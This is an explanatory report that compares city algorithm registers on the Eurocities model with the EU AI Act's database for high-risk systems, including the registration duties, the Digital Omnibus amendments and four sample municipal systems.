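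The broadest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), a report from the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI. It lists 79 registers of public-sector algorithms worldwide, of which 69 were active. To be included, a register had to be online and give at least basic details, such as each system's name, purpose and responsible body. National bodies had published 49 of the 79, and regional or local bodies 17.

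Most registers named each system and described what it did, but had relatively little information on accountability. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found no register that disclosed who had benefited from a system or been harmed by it, or whether officials had overturned decisions made with its help. Dutch registers did better on some other points, as they tended to explain why the public body had adopted the system, whether it used personal data and how staff oversaw it. Similarly, the holiday-rental entry describes human oversight in detail but gives no results.

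These findings support part of Cath and Jansen's criticism. A register can tell residents that a system exists without giving them what they need to challenge it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena examined what registers contain and left the question of who uses them to later case studies, so the cities' claim that registers build trust is still plausible but unproven.

### How many cities use the standard

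There is no reliable count of cities that use the Eurocities standard. At the launch, Eurocities said that all the participating cities would soon publish registers. But Tanguy De Lestre, an innovation officer for the Brussels region, told Wray that the region's next step "might be an algorithm register, it might be something else". Sixteen months after the launch, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena still listed four registers linked to the Eurocities initiative as under construction.

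Barcelona's register has been delayed or is at least hard to find. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023) announced that the common model would come into operation that year. The council's new AI strategy, *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), lists the city's work on the standard among the achievements of 2021 to 2023, but describes public access to the information as something the standard is meant to provide. It is unclear how many entries Barcelona has published, if any.

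The Dutch cities have published far more, mainly through the national register. On 5 June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries there, Rotterdam 28 and Eindhoven 6, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam's total had grown from 41 in 2024, when the city's own register website showed only four. Its total can't be compared directly with Helsinki's nine, because it includes ordinary engineering software and other systems that Helsinki might not count as AI.

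The national register grew from 347 entries in 2024 to 1,450 in June 2026, with 513 public bodies taking part. Utrecht had 45 entries and The Hague 43, both more than Rotterdam, although neither had worked on the Eurocities standard. Maastricht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. The national register uses its own publication standard, so its growth is weak evidence of how many cities have adopted the Eurocities one.

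## How the EU database compares with the city registers

The AI Act makes registration compulsory for some of the systems that cities have so far listed by choice. The EU database covers far fewer systems than a city register can, and a city has to supply less information about each one, but it can no longer leave out a high-risk system because listing it would be inconvenient.

### From providers to public bodies

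The Commission's 2021 proposal included a database but gave users of AI systems, such as cities, no role in it. Article 51 required the provider of a high-risk system from Annex III to register it before putting it on the market or into service. Article 60 required the Commission to run the database and open it to the public. Residents could have looked up the benefits software that a company sold, but not which cities had bought it.

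In its position of 6 December 2022, the Council extended registration to public bodies. Before using a high-risk system, they would have to register themselves and select the system in the database. The Council exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, as well as bodies using AI in critical infrastructure. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that public bodies and "gatekeepers", the largest online platform companies, register their use of each high-risk system.

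Article 49 of the final Act combines the two versions, requiring public bodies to "register themselves, select the system and register its use". The final Act drops the duty for gatekeepers, although its preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets private deployers register voluntarily.

Negotiators settled much of the text on registration early. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 25 September, lists the registration article and the annex on what a registration contains among the texts ready for confirmation at the trilogue meeting of 2 and 3 October.

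The published Eurocities standard cannot be the origin of the duty, because Eurocities released it on 19 January 2023, six weeks after the Council had adopted its wording on public bodies. The Parliament voted five months after the release and could have drawn on the standard, but there is no evidence that it did. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers are older than the Commission's proposal and may have made the idea familiar. But in 2021 the Commission only offered to support such registers and left public users out of the database it proposed.

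### What a city must enter

A public body must register before it first uses a high-risk system from Annex III. The same applies to anyone acting on its behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits service. The current list of required information, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, has five items for deployers:

- the deployer's name and contact details
- the name and contact details of the person who submits the entry
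- a link to the provider's entry for the system
- a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment
- a summary of the data protection impact assessment, where one is required

The provider's entry in the database describes the system's intended purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, and normally includes the instructions for use. A provider may sell the same product to hundreds of cities, so its entry will contain few local facts. The city does not have to add a description or explain how it uses the system.

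Residents can get those facts only from the two summaries, so how much they learn will depend on how fully the city reports its findings. The summaries may also overlap, because the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) lets a city reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the other assessment.

Even so, the EU database is stricter than the existing registers about impact assessments. Amsterdam left the impact assessment field empty in some of its entries. A city could not do this in the EU database for a high-risk system if the law required it to carry out the assessment.

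A city that has its own system built must file the provider's entry as well. If it buys one, it must check that the supplier has registered. Under *Article 26* of the AI Act, a public body that finds that a system it plans to use is missing from the database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. This rule, which the Omnibus left unchanged, gives suppliers a commercial reason to register, since they could otherwise lose their public customers.

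### Policing, migration and critical infrastructure

The public will not see every entry. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read. Deployers of these systems enter only the first three of the five items, so the secure section will not include summaries of the impact assessments.

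The final Act is somewhat stricter than the Council's 2022 text, which did not require these authorities to register. But it does not require the public registration that civil society groups demanded.

The usual registration duties don't cover high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Member states have to register these systems "at national level" instead. Article 49 does not specify what an entry must contain or whether the public can read it, so residents of two countries could have very different access to information about the same product.

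### The two models side by side

| | City register on the Eurocities model | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | The city, if it chooses to | The provider, and each public body that uses the system |
| Which systems | Any algorithm, whatever its risk | High-risk systems in Annex III; also systems in its areas that the provider considers not high-risk, which only the provider registers |
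| When | Whenever the city decides, ideally during development | Before the system goes on the market or into use |
| Facts about local use | Purpose, decision-making process, data, human oversight, how to object | Summaries of the impact assessments |
| Who can read the entries | Anyone | Anyone, except for policing and migration; national rules decide for critical infrastructure |
| What happens on failure | No legal penalty | The city may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered; fines are possible |

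The fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies, including cities, can be fined.

The EU database makes it easier to search across public bodies than separate city registers do. Article 71 of the AI Act requires public entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, and each deployer's entry links to the provider's. A journalist could therefore, in principle, find every public body that uses a particular company's recruitment software. With city registers, the journalist would have to search each one separately, and many cities have none.

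### Four city systems

Of the four actual municipal systems below, only the benefits software would clearly appear in the public part of the EU database with the city's name. Classifying them is still partly guesswork, because the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were only a draft when the Omnibus was published in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

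#### Benefit eligibility

The social assistance software is high-risk, so the supplier would register the product in the EU database, and the city would register its use there and add the two summaries. On a city register, residents could also read how staff treat the recommendation and how to object to a decision, if the city chose to list the system and fill in those fields.

Tools that do not directly evaluate eligibility are harder to classify. "Smart check", for example, helped Amsterdam choose which applications to investigate. A supplier could argue that such a tool only sorts files and that staff evaluate eligibility. But an investigation can determine whether an applicant gets the money, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal data probably profiles them. If it does, the supplier cannot use the exemption for low-risk systems.

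Amsterdam's automated benefit form for self-employed people may not be AI in the legal sense if it only applies fixed rules. It would then not appear in the EU database, even though it makes decisions about people's income.

#### Traffic control

AI for managing road traffic is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus narrowed this term to exclude software that serves solely to improve efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

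A city might use an AI system to adjust the timing of traffic lights and shorten queues. If a separate controller prevents conflicting green lights, a failure of the AI would mostly cause delays, and the system is probably not high-risk. Without that controller, the same failure could cause a crash, so the system would be high-risk, but it would go on a national list instead of the EU database. Amsterdam or Helsinki could put either version on its own register.

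#### Ranking holiday-rental reports

Amsterdam's former algorithm for ranking reports of illegal holiday rentals does not clearly fit Annex III, which has no category for housing inspections. The nearest category is law enforcement, which includes systems that profile people while detecting criminal offences. Breaches of rental rules are usually administrative, so the algorithm would probably fall outside that category. The Act's preamble similarly excludes systems used in administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities.

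If a regulator treated the inspectors as a law enforcement authority, the entry would go into the closed section of the EU database. Either way, residents would find nothing in the public section. Amsterdam's city register, by contrast, describes the data, the method and the role of staff.

The Omnibus makes it easier to check such a ranking for bias by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary. Deployers don't have to run this check, and the EU database has no separate field for the result.

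The Dutch register still lists this algorithm and "Smart check", although both are now out of use and neither would have to be registered in the EU database.

#### A library chatbot

Recommending books is not a high-risk use, so neither Helsinki nor its supplier has to register a library chatbot in the EU database. Helsinki lists its chatbots on its own register anyway.

### The dispute over Article 49(2)

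Under Article 49(2), a provider must register a system in an Annex III area even if it judges the system not to be high-risk, for example because the system only carries out a narrow procedural task. Negotiators developed this rule in September 2023 as a safeguard, because providers would be allowed to classify their own products. According to the Council's note from that month, registration and written documentation would ensure "traceability and oversight", and authorities could carry out random checks.

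In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for these systems as part of the Digital Omnibus. It presented the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers whose systems perform tasks that are not high-risk. According to *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, industry largely welcomed the proposal, but civil society and some legislators feared it would create a loophole in enforcement. Under the proposal, a supplier could have classified its product as not high-risk without leaving a public record. Authorities could still have asked for its reasoning, but only if they knew the product existed.

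The Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion and chose a simpler form of registration, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. The final regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the provider's entry no longer includes the short summary of why the system is not high-risk or the list of member states where it is available. The entry still shows which legal exemption the provider relies on.

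Cities have to register only their use of high-risk systems, so residents may not be able to find out from the EU database whether their city uses an exempt one. If a supplier decides that its benefits tool is exempt because it only prepares files for staff, the database would show the product, its purpose and the exemption, but no city would have to declare that it used the tool. Since the Omnibus, the entry would not show the country either. A voluntary city register could provide this information.

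The Omnibus deleted the list of member states, but because of a small drafting error, the rules for the closed section still refer to it.

Eurocities has no known position on the deletion of Article 49(2) or on the Omnibus as a whole. The wider Living-in.EU alliance complained in April 2026 that the proposed delay made planning harder, but its complaint was about the timetable.

### Start dates and systems already in use

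Most high-risk duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. These duties include the fundamental rights impact assessment and the ban on using unregistered systems. The start date for registration itself is less clear, because the Omnibus did not postpone Article 49. The registration duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*.

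Henning (2026) pointed out in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore already have to register. This reading leads to odd results for cities, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet and a city cannot summarise the findings of an assessment it does not yet have to make.

Article 111 probably removes most of the problem. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. An older Q&A on the Commission's website gives the deadline as the end of 2030, but the regulation sets the August date.

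The exemption applies to a type of product rather than to each copy. If a supplier first sells its benefits software in 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, a city that buys it in 2029 still has until August 2030 to comply. A product first sold in 2028 would have to meet the rules from the start, and the city would have to register before using it.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act delays let high-risk systems dodge oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives suppliers an incentive to market riskier systems before the rules begin. The incentive is weaker for products sold to cities than to companies, because the exemption for public authorities has an end date. But a city could still use a high-risk system for more than two years after December 2027 without telling the public through the EU database.

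### The state of the database

The EU database is not yet working. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission appeared to have postponed its launch to the second half of 2027. If it launches then, suppliers and cities will have at most a few months to enter their systems before the main duties begin.

The European Commission has a public proof-of-concept site, whose *Deployments* page listed 22 uses of high-risk systems in August 2026 and displayed 15 of them. At least some were apparently test entries, with deployers called "Demo Deployer", "TestPTS" and "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". Eleven of the 15 were dated 18 June 2026. The page listed the Municipality of Vienna as the deployer of an education system called "VisionAI 3000", but this is no evidence that Vienna uses it, because the page listed five other deployers for the same product, including a Stockholm border agency and "Demo Deployer".
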